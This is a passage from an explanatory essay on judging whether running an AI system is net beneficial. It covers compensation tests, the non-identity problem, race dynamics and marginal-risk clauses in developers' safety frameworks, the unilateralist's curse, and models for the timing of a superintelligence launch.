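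| Group | Effect of running the AI | Possible payment | Effect after the payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents | +60 | −30 | +30 |
| Software supplier | +30 | −15 | +15 |
| Human translators | −40 | +45 | +5 |

The AI fails the Pareto test because the translators lose. It passes the *compensation test*, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in 1939. A change passes this test if the winners could pay the losers enough to cover their losses and still be better off. The last two columns show that they could.

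The compensation test's main weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to make the payment. Suppose an extra dollar matters three times as much to the translators as to the others. Without compensation, the net difference in wellbeing is 60 + 30 − 3 × 40 = −30. If the city pays them, the net difference is 30 + 15 + 3 × 5 = 60. The AI passes the test either way, so anyone who claims it is net beneficial has to state whether the payment is part of the plan.

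The Pareto test has the opposite fault. A widely used AI will almost always leave somebody worse off, and it fails the test even if the only loss is one translator's dollar. Cluelessness makes the test harder to pass, since the AI can't pass if even one person's comparison is indeterminate. Kollin and colleagues discuss a more lenient test, *Super-Strong Pareto*, on which an option wins if it is better for someone and not determinately worse for anyone. Running the AI for Ann's sake passes this test, although it is sure to reduce the total.

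### People who exist either way, and people who don't

All these tests assume that we can compare how well off the same person is in both worlds. For people born long after an AI comes into wide use, we usually can't. The AI changes when people meet and conceive, so after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed without it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the *non-identity problem* and discussed it at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, a community uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for a couple of centuries, and then their descendants live much worse. But if the community had saved the resources, people would have married different partners and had different children, so these descendants would never have existed. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to name anyone the community's choice has harmed.

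Suppose, similarly, that an AI manages a country's farms. It raises yields for fifty years and exhausts the soil. The numbers give each person's wellbeing, where anything above zero is a life worth living:

| Group | With the AI | Without the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A million people who exist either way | 65 | 60 |
| A million later people who exist only with the AI | 40 | – |
| A million later people who exist only without it | – | 70 |

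The AI seems to pass the Pareto test. Everyone who exists in both worlds gains 5, and running the AI makes nobody in either world worse off. There is also nobody to compensate, because the people who would have had good soil never exist.

### Person-affecting and impersonal answers

*Person-affecting* views hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. The narrowest version counts only people who exist in both worlds, so the net difference is +5 million. Counting only people now alive gives much the same result. This removes most of the cluelessness about the distant future, because nobody alive then would exist in both worlds. It also explains why many people feel no duty to have children just because the children would be happy.

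But the narrow version justifies exhausting the soil, and under it an AI would get no credit for raising later people's wellbeing from 70 to 90. Many of its defenders make an exception for lives that are not worth living, because otherwise filling the future with misery would not count against an AI.

Some philosophers count existence as a benefit to whoever receives it. Suppose we do the same, and count only the people who will actually exist. If we run the AI, those people include a million who have gained 40 each by being born, and together with the existing people they are better off by 45 million. If we leave it off, a different million people have gained 70 each by being born and the existing people have lost 5 each, so the total is 65 million in favour of leaving it off. Each decision looks right once we have made it, so this way of counting doesn't help someone who hasn't decided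 yet.

We could also match people across the two worlds by the role they play. Kollin and colleagues mention such a proposal by Christopher Meacham, because bracketing also needs to compare how each beneficiary does under both options. For example, we could compare the eldest child on a certain farm in 2150 with whoever would have been the eldest child there without the AI. Each person in the later generation is then worse off by 30, and the net difference is 5 − 30 = −25 million. The matching becomes arbitrary when one world has more people than the other. Kollin and colleagues suggest that it may be better to compare regions of space and time instead of people.

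*Impersonal* views compare how good the two worlds are, whoever lives in them. Adding up wellbeing gives 65 + 40 = 105 million with the AI and 60 + 70 = 130 million without it, so the net difference is again −25 million. But the verdict may depend on how we combine people's wellbeing. Suppose the world with the AI has two million later people at 40 instead of one million. Its total rises to 145 million, which makes the AI net beneficial by 15 million, but its average is about 48, compared with 65 without the AI, so averaging still favours not running it. Adding up totals also leads to what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

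For effects on later generations, the impersonal comparison is more convincing, at least when the populations are about the same size. The reason to protect the soil seems to remain even if the AI also changes who will farm it. People can also sometimes make this comparison in advance. An agronomist may be able to predict that the soil will be exhausted, even though nobody can predict who will be born in 2150.

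## When someone else would run a similar system

If a developer leaves an AI off, a rival may run a similar one instead. Developers of advanced models often give this as a reason to go ahead, and some have written it into their safety rules. The argument can be correct for each developer and still lead them all to a result none wanted.

### Replacement in the baseline

Let q be the probability that others run a similar system if the developer doesn't. The baseline is then

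$$q\,V(\text{others run}) + (1-q)\,V(\text{nobody runs}).$$

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are each deciding whether to run a powerful AI. They agree about how good each result would be for the world, and for now they care about nothing else:

| | Birch stays off | Birch runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder stays off | 0 | −10 |
| Alder runs | −10 | −8 |

Two systems are slightly better than one here because each helps people defend against the other's accidents.

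If Alder is sure that Birch will run, q is 1 and the baseline is −10. If Alder runs too, the value rises to −8, so Alder's net difference is +2. Birch reasons the same way about Alder and also gets +2. Both companies run, and the value is −8, 8 below the joint baseline of 0 where neither runs.

Each company is right that the other will run its system, but each treats its own system as the second. The first system lowers the world's value from 0 to −10, and the second raises it from −10 to −8. Both companies therefore claim an improvement of 2, and neither accounts for the loss of 10.

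If Alder isn't sure what Birch will do, and Birch's choice doesn't depend on Alder's, the net difference of running is

$$\Delta = \big[-8q - 10(1-q)\big] - \big[-10q\big] = 12q - 10.$$

This is positive only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%. At 90%, joining is worth 0.8. At 70%, it is worth −1.6.

The relevant probability, q, is the chance that Birch runs its system *if Alder doesn't run one*. Suppose Birch is building a system only because Alder is, and would stop if Alder did. Alder might see Birch building and put q near 1, but the correct value is 0. Running then leads to −8 and not running leads to 0, so Alder's own net difference is −8, the same as the joint one.

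### What would keep both companies from running

Neither company has a reason to start while both are off, because running alone would take the world from 0 to −10, and neither has a reason to stop while both are running. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Companies that care only about the world don't have to sacrifice anything to reach the better result, but each has to be confident enough that the other will stay off.

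The problem gets harder if each company also values its own profit, say at 11 if it runs alone and 5 if they share the market. If Birch stays off, Alder gets −10 + 11 = 1 from running, which beats 0. If Birch runs, Alder gets −8 + 5 = −3 from joining, which beats −10. So Alder does better by running whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. Both end up at −3, when they could have had 0 by both staying off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer solves it, because a company that trusts its rival to stay off has a reason to take the whole market.

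A penalty of 2 for running would make running alone worth −1, so two companies that were both off would stay off. But if both were already running, each would still prefer −3 − 2 = −5 to the −10 it would get by stopping alone. A company would stop first only if the penalty were above 7, so in this example ending the race takes a much larger penalty than preventing it.

The companies could also agree that each will keep its system off as long as the other does. If each can quickly detect that the other has started and respond by starting its own, neither can run alone for long. Alder is then choosing between both running, worth −3 to it, and neither running, worth 0. The agreement needs no fine, but it needs reliable detection, and it fails if even a short head start is very valuable.

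Real companies would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. OpenAI argued that such standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It suggested basing capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Each company could then believe that only it was within the limit.

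Running an AI carefully also costs money, which a rival can save by skipping precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing those models need.

Competitors who agree to hold back may also break competition law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a US antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement not to run dangerous systems could also keep prices high. A government could reduce this problem by setting and enforcing the limit itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier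 AI, part II* proposes that companies act together while governments change the companies' incentives and help with monitoring.

### Marginal risk

The comparison with what others provide is most developed in the debate about releasing model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and keep using it even if the developer changes its mind about releasing it.

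*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should judge the release of an open model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what already exists. A related policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), names two possible baselines: closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and pre-existing technologies.

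Their framework has six steps. Here they are for an invented case, in which criminals use a speech model to imitate people's relatives and ask for money:

1. *Specify the threat.* Who would do it, with what tools, and to whom?
2. *Estimate the existing risk.* Criminals already commit 1,000 such frauds a month with older software.
3. *Examine the existing defences.* Banks delay large transfers, for example.
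4. *Give evidence of the marginal risk.* Analysts estimate that there would be 1,050 frauds a month if the company published the weights.
5. *Ask how hard it is to defend against the addition.* Longer delays might stop most of the extra frauds.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The estimate might assume, for instance, that criminals don't combine the model with other tools.

The marginal risk of publishing the weights is 50 frauds a month compared with older software. If the company could instead offer the model as a monitored online service that would lead to 1,030 frauds a month, the marginal risk compared with that service is 20. The company can use the first figure to decide whether to release the model at all, and the second to decide how to release it.

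When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to existing research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models. Some apparent disagreements arose because researchers had studied different steps or made different assumptions. The lack of evidence doesn't mean the risk is small. The fourth step often requires measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it.

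In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used marginal risk in its advice to the government on open weights, and recommended monitoring them but not restricting them yet. AI companies later applied the same reasoning to their competitors. This changes the baseline from existing software, which analysts can study, to a forecast of what a rival will release. That release may depend on what the company itself does.

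The net difference depends on marginal benefit as well as marginal risk. If rivals would cause much of the harm anyway, they would probably provide much of the benefit too. Suppose a company's model brings benefits of 50 and harms of 20 compared with having no such model, and a rival's model would bring benefits of 45 and harms of 19. The net difference between the two models is (50 − 45) − (20 − 19) = 4. If the company counted its full benefit but only its marginal harm, it would overstate the difference as 50 − 1 = 49.

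### Clauses about rivals

Several companies have published frameworks that specify the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a dangerous level of capability. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

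Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The conditions do prevent one kind of race, because if two companies each had to stay more protective than the other, neither could use the other as an excuse for lowering its safeguards. But a third company with no such rule could still lead both to lower theirs. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

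Google DeepMind's 2025 framework contained a broader condition, that the company's adoption of the listed protections "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta built the comparison into its 2025 framework's definition of danger, reserving the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a plain reading, a model that only matched what people could already get elsewhere wouldn't qualify, however dangerous the scenario.

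Anthropic made the largest change. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safeguards fell behind, regardless of what rivals did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave competition as one of several reasons. It also said that tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to build. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". On competition, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments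 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. In the Alder and Birch example, this is the claim that −8 is better than −10.

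The policy makes two firm commitments to delay, which depend on rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |

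The first row covers a low q, where not running the system would keep such systems out of the world for a while. The second covers rivals who are already careful. Neither commitment applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is the case people worry about most, though Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

The policy also limits how the company can use the argument. In a "marginal risk analysis", Anthropic argues that its systems add relatively little risk, given the "risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies partly on this argument when the industry's total risk is high, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term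 Benefit Trust, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when one of its models poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. These requirements are useful because they stop the company from presenting a model as safe just because it is not much worse than competitors' models.

When a company abandons a promise, it can change what its rivals expect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. If a company stops believing that its rivals would hold back, its estimate of q goes up, which makes running its own system look better.

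### The case for taking part

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends building advanced AI by arguing that a company that acts responsibly can make the total risk lower than if it didn't exist. The company can publish safety techniques that others adopt, and it can make safety a way to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also argues that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

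Amodei also concedes that a company can influence others more when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The net effect depends on whether the influence outweighs the speedup. Suppose that without the company there is a 60% chance that someone builds a dangerous system within ten years, and a 20% chance of disaster if they do. The total risk is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. With the company, better techniques cut the chance of disaster from such a system to 15%, but competition raises the chance that someone builds one to 90%. The total risk rises to 13.5%, even though each system is safer. If competition raised the chance of building one only to 70%, the total would be 10.5% and the company would have helped.

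Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so the company's safety record can't show whether running its AI was better than not running it. Amodei's recruiting story is evidence that rivals copy good practices. It also weakens the claim that rivals would act the same way whatever Anthropic did, because companies that respond to each other's safety practices probably respond to each other's releases as well.

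In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the idea that any particular AI future is inevitable. Regulation changes what is profitable, so it can change q. Karpf also points out that Anthropic, which warns about the AI race, is currently winning it. A small company far behind the leader can perhaps treat the frontier as fixed, but the leader has more influence over where the frontier is and what investors expect other companies to build.

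Recent behaviour suggests that q is not always close to 1. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September 2026, which hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic delayed the training of a new model by six weeks. These short delays show that a company can stop for a while without an agreement that binds its rivals, but they don't show that either company would give up a system for good.

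### A baseline that gets worse with each release

Even if every company estimates its marginal risk correctly, the total risk can keep rising. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1% with the tools available in 2023. Ten companies then release models one after another, and each release adds 0.3 percentage points. Every company has a rule against adding more than 0.5 points. All ten releases pass, and the yearly chance rises to 4%, because each company compares its model with a world that already contains the earlier ones.

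The marginal risk calculation can fail completely when models are equally capable. If two published models both give the same dangerous instructions, withdrawing only one leaves the instructions available, so each has a marginal risk of zero, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger. Each model looks harmless because its developer assumes the other is on, whereas the two trading systems in an earlier example looked harmless because a regulator assessed each as if the other were off.

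One solution is to fix the baseline at a date. Anthropic does this in one of its thresholds, for models that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic gives an example of what "otherwise" means: a world with access only to the best models of 2023. A competitor's release in 2026 doesn't change that baseline, so it can't make a dangerous model look ordinary. In the example with ten companies, a limit of 0.5 points above the 2023 level would stop the second release.

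But a fixed baseline doesn't measure the effect of stopping a single release. Stopping only the tenth would reduce the yearly chance from 4% to 3.7%, so 0.3 points is the correct figure for a company that controls nothing else. A regulator that can stop all ten should use the 3 points they add together. A company that helps write the industry's rules, or that others tend to follow, has some influence over the other releases, so it has good reason to report both figures.

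### The unilateralist's curse

So far this section has assumed that the companies agree about how harmful the systems are. If they disagree, one of them can run a harmful system even when all of them mean well and most judge it correctly. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

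Suppose the true net difference of running some AI is −1, and five actors each estimate it independently. Their estimates are right on average but have a standard error of 1, so each actor has about a 16% chance of finding the AI net beneficial. If any one of them can run it, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.841^5 \approx 0.58.$$

With ten actors it would be 82%. This can happen even if nobody is reckless, because the decision falls to whoever errs most on the side of optimism, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

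Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. An actor who can't talk to the others can suppose that its own decision matters, which would mean the others have considered the same choice and declined, and so require a higher estimate before acting. Or the actors can defer to a group procedure, such as a vote, even when they disagree with the result. Under their general *principle of conformity*, each actor should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the curse.

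The table compares some of these rules for the five actors, and adds a case where the AI is really worth +1:

| Rule for running the AI | Chance it runs if it is worth −1 | Chance it runs if it is worth +1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any actor with a positive estimate runs it | 58% | Over 99% |
| Any actor with an estimate above 0.83 runs it | 16% | Over 98% |
| A majority must have positive estimates | 3% | 97% |
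| The average estimate must be positive | 1% | 99% |
| All five must have positive estimates | 0.01% | 42% |

Averaging does best overall because it uses all the information. The last row shows the curse in reverse. When everyone has a veto, one pessimistic error is enough to block a good project, and this happens 58% of the time. An international body that required unanimous consent before anyone ran an AI would have this problem.

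One objection to a rule of conformity is that the dissenter is sometimes right. Whistleblowers act against their group's judgement, and such a rule would have silenced some of them. The figures for majority voting are based on the assumption that everyone's estimate is equally good, so they are no reason to defer to colleagues who haven't read the evidence or who have something to hide. Even then, an actor should consider how many others in the same position have felt just as sure and been wrong.

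The AI industry also fits the model imperfectly. Companies read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors aren't independent. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of running the harmful AI would be 16%, whether or not they averaged their estimates. Commercial interest also pushes estimates up. If it raised every estimate by 0.5, the chance that at least one company went ahead would be 84%, and the average would still be positive 13% of the time. Pooling reduces random errors but not a bias that everyone shares, which is a good reason to include people with no stake in the product. Constantin reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it would match Anthropic's commitment to have outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Evaluators at different companies could provide something closer to the pooled estimate by comparing their findings,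 if the companies allowed it.

The curse also strengthens the argument from replacement. In the example with five actors, a careful company that finds the AI harmful knows there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the other four will disagree and run it. With eleven others, the chance is about 85%. With the values in the first table (−10 if one or more other systems run, −8 if the careful company joins them), an 85% chance would be just high enough for the company to run a system it believes the world would be better without.

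## Running a superintelligent AI now, later or never

The companies in the previous section had to guess what their rivals would do. Suppose instead that one decision binds everyone, so nobody runs a superintelligence unless humanity as a whole chooses to.

Let G be the value of the future if the superintelligence works as people hope, B its value if the superintelligence fails disastrously, and N the value of never running one. If the probability of failure is p, running it is net beneficial when

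$$(1-p)G + pB > N, \quad\text{which means}\quad p < \frac{G-N}{G-B}.$$

The fraction divides how much better success is than a world without superintelligence by how much better success is than failure. Suppose success is worth 100 and failure, meaning human extinction, is worth 0. If the world without superintelligence is worth 40, running a superintelligence is net beneficial as long as the risk of extinction is below 60%. If that world is worth 90, the risk must be below 10%.

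Some researchers' estimates of the risk fall between these limits. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within the next decade (quoted in Smith (2026), *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Two people who accept Irving's 50% can still disagree about running a superintelligence if one values the world without it at 40 and the other at 90.

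Neither estimate is quite p, the chance of failure if someone runs a particular system at a particular time. Irving's 50% has to cover futures in which nobody builds such a system. If there is an 80% chance that somebody builds one, and it can kill everyone only if it is built, the risk once it exists is 0.5/0.8, or about 63%. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it, which means each way of building a superintelligence has its own p.

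### What the world is worth without it

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people underestimate how bad not building superintelligence would be. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics of AI often make, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

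N also has to include the risk that civilisation ends in another way, such as a war or an engineered pandemic. Suppose a peaceful future without superintelligence is worth 80, but there is a one in four chance that some other catastrophe reduces it to 0. Then N is 60, and the acceptable risk from superintelligence rises from 20% to 40%.

Progress that people would make anyway moves N in the other direction. Someone replying to Bostrom asked why the main calculation left out the chance that ordinary biotechnology will greatly extend lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving bodies for later revival, would make it better for people now alive to wait longer.

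N also includes the benefits of weaker AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If systems well short of superintelligence can do that, the cures don't require a superintelligence and are no reason to run one. Suppose the cures are worth 20 and N is 40 without them. Including them raises N to 60 and lowers the limit from 60% to 40%.

### Waiting for a safer system

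So far the choice has been between running the AI now and never running it. The table adds the option of waiting ten years while researchers make the system safer. Success is worth slightly less after the wait because some people die before it comes.

| Choice | Chance of failure | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run it now | 30% | 100 | 70 |
| Wait ten years, then run it | 10% | 95 | 85.5 |
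| Never run it | – | – | 40 |

Running the system now is better than never running it by 30, but worse than waiting by 15.5. The break-even formula still works if we replace N with 85.5, the value of waiting. The highest acceptable risk for running it now then falls from 60% to 14.5%.

Waiting is better only if it makes the system safer. If the risk is still 30% after ten years, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 95 = 66.5, so running the system now is better.

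### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003) made an early argument about delay in *Astronomical Waste*. With very advanced technology, an enormous number of people could live happy lives throughout the reachable universe, so every year of delay means that many lives worth living never happen. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that standard utilitarians should maximise safety rather than speed, where safety means the probability that people eventually colonise the universe.

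Suppose such a civilisation could last a billion years. Delaying it by a year would lose about a billionth of its value, while raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of it. One percentage point of safety is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years.

Delay is much worse if the wait is itself dangerous. If other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, waiting a hundred years carries a risk of almost 10%. Waiting is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from the superintelligence by more than that.

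### How much risk extra income is worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) studies a different benefit, faster economic growth. He asks when people should continue the rapid progress of AI and when they should stop, given that it may make them much richer or kill them all. Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes a simple version in which AI has a 1% chance of ending the world in each year that people use it. The total risk reaches one in three after about 40 years.

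The answer depends heavily on the *curvature of utility*, or how quickly extra income stops making people better off. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and Jones finds that large gains in consumption can be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists measure curvature by the coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. In Jones's models, the acceptable risk is far lower when the coefficient is 2 or above.

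A single gamble, simpler than Jones's models, shows how this works. Let extinction be worth 0 and life at today's income be worth 6, in units where a 1% rise in today's income adds about 0.01. These are the highest risks worth accepting for different gains, by the break-even formula:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Income rises 50-fold | Income rises 1,000-fold | Income rises without limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
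| 1 (logarithmic) | 39% | 54% | Approaches 100% |
| 2 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

In the second row, no amount of income can raise the value of life from 6 to more than 7, so the limit can't exceed 1/7. Jones finds the same caution even in "singularity" scenarios, where growth becomes explosive, as long as utility is bounded in this way.

Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, identifies three main factors that determine how much risk is acceptable in Jones's simple model: the growth AI brings, the threat it poses and the curvature of utility. Jones says nobody can measure the parameters precisely. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a number from the model, since no society has ever been 50 times as rich as today's richest, and the curvature at that level could change the acceptable risk from 8% to 39%.

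Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would help them live longer. This makes sense because a second healthy decade may add nearly as much to a rich person's life as the first, whereas a second house adds little.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper is mainly about those extra years. It takes a person-affecting view and counts only people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. The break-even risk is then

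$$\frac{1400-40}{1400-0} \approx 97.1\%.$$

The limit is much lower if superintelligence helps less. If it only raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit is 33%, or 67% if those 60 years are also twice as good.

Bostrom then asks when to launch. In the basic model, ordinary causes kill people at a constant rate $m_0$ = 1/40 a year before a launch and $m_1$ = 1/1400 after a successful one. Meanwhile, safety work reduces the risk of failure by a fixed proportion each year. People should wait until another moment's delay would cost as many expected years of life as it gained. This happens when the risk has fallen to

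$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+\lambda}.$$

Here λ is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year. At that rate, p* is about 19%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. People live an average of 700 more years if the AI is launched immediately, about 910 if it is launched after that wait, and 40 if it is never launched. Launching immediately is therefore 660 years better than never launching but 210 years worse than waiting.

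The table gives the best waiting times for other starting points:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
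| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Waits are longest when progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any progress, waiting achieves little while people keep dying.

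If people care 3% less about each successive year, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years today and the ordinary one about 18. The limit for running the system now instead of never then drops from 97% to 44%. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72%. Bostrom also lets extra years become less valuable the more of them someone has, which makes the best waits somewhat longer. His curvature is only 0.26, but it applies to years of life, not income, so it doesn't contradict Jones's more cautious results.

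In Bostrom's more elaborate models, researchers can work on the finished system before anyone launches it. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, then more slowly. The best pause before launch is about nine months if today's risk is 20%, and about 16 months if it is 50%.

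In Bostrom's model, if developers could also speed up the first five years, it would often be best to do so to reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice assumes that researchers will learn a great deal in the months after a dangerous system exists, and there is not yet any evidence for this from such a system.

Safety tests can also change the best launch date. In the same scenario, people who don't know the initial risk might run a test each time safety work has cut it by another fifth. They then wait 3.2 years on average instead of 1.3, and the average risk at launch is 17% instead of 20%. In some other scenarios, good test results let them launch earlier. Bostrom notes that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

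The constant death rate in these models exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. At 1/40 a year, about 2.5% of people die in the first year. But 62 million deaths a year is about 0.8% of the eight billion people alive, because most of them are young enough to have decades left. Suppose their death rate has risen to 1.2% by the time a launch is due. The risk then has to fall to about 10% before launch, instead of 19%, and if it starts at 50%, the best wait is about 16 years instead of 9.4. The comparison between now and never doesn't change, because life expectancy without superintelligence is still 40 years.

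### Why counting future people changes the limit

For someone who cares only about people now alive, dying of cancer during a pause is as bad as dying in an AI disaster. On an impersonal view, which counts everyone who may ever live, the two are very different, because later generations can still enjoy what superintelligence makes possible if some people die during the pause, but not if a disaster kills everyone.

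We can express this by changing the cost of waiting in Bostrom's formula. Replace the ordinary death rate with the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity's future, and suppose this is 0.1%. If safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, people should launch only when it has fallen to

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.105} \approx 0.9\%.$$

If the risk starts at 50%, this takes about 38 years. The AI and the speed of safety work are the same as before, but the wait is four times as long and the final risk is about a twentieth as large.

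Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used this sort of trade-off and found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors should accept more risk, since they may not live to see a later launch. Binder drew the worrying conclusion that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because it may lead such actors to launch sooner.

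But counting future people doesn't always lower the acceptable risk. If humanity could never spread beyond Earth without superintelligence, never running it might be worth only 1 on a scale where success is worth 100. The highest acceptable risk for running it now rather than never would then be 99%. An impersonal view makes people cautious mainly because they could run a safer system later.

Even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. A commenter on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years, which cuts the final risk to about 6%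 and still leaves them a life expectancy of about 1,000 years.

### Replies to the 2026 paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom argues that Bostrom's calculation leaves out most of what people care about. Even people alive now may want humanity to continue after them, and many would turn down a thousand-year life if it came with a large risk of extinction. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people want to save their grandparents. Haggstrom replies that this covers only relatives who already exist.

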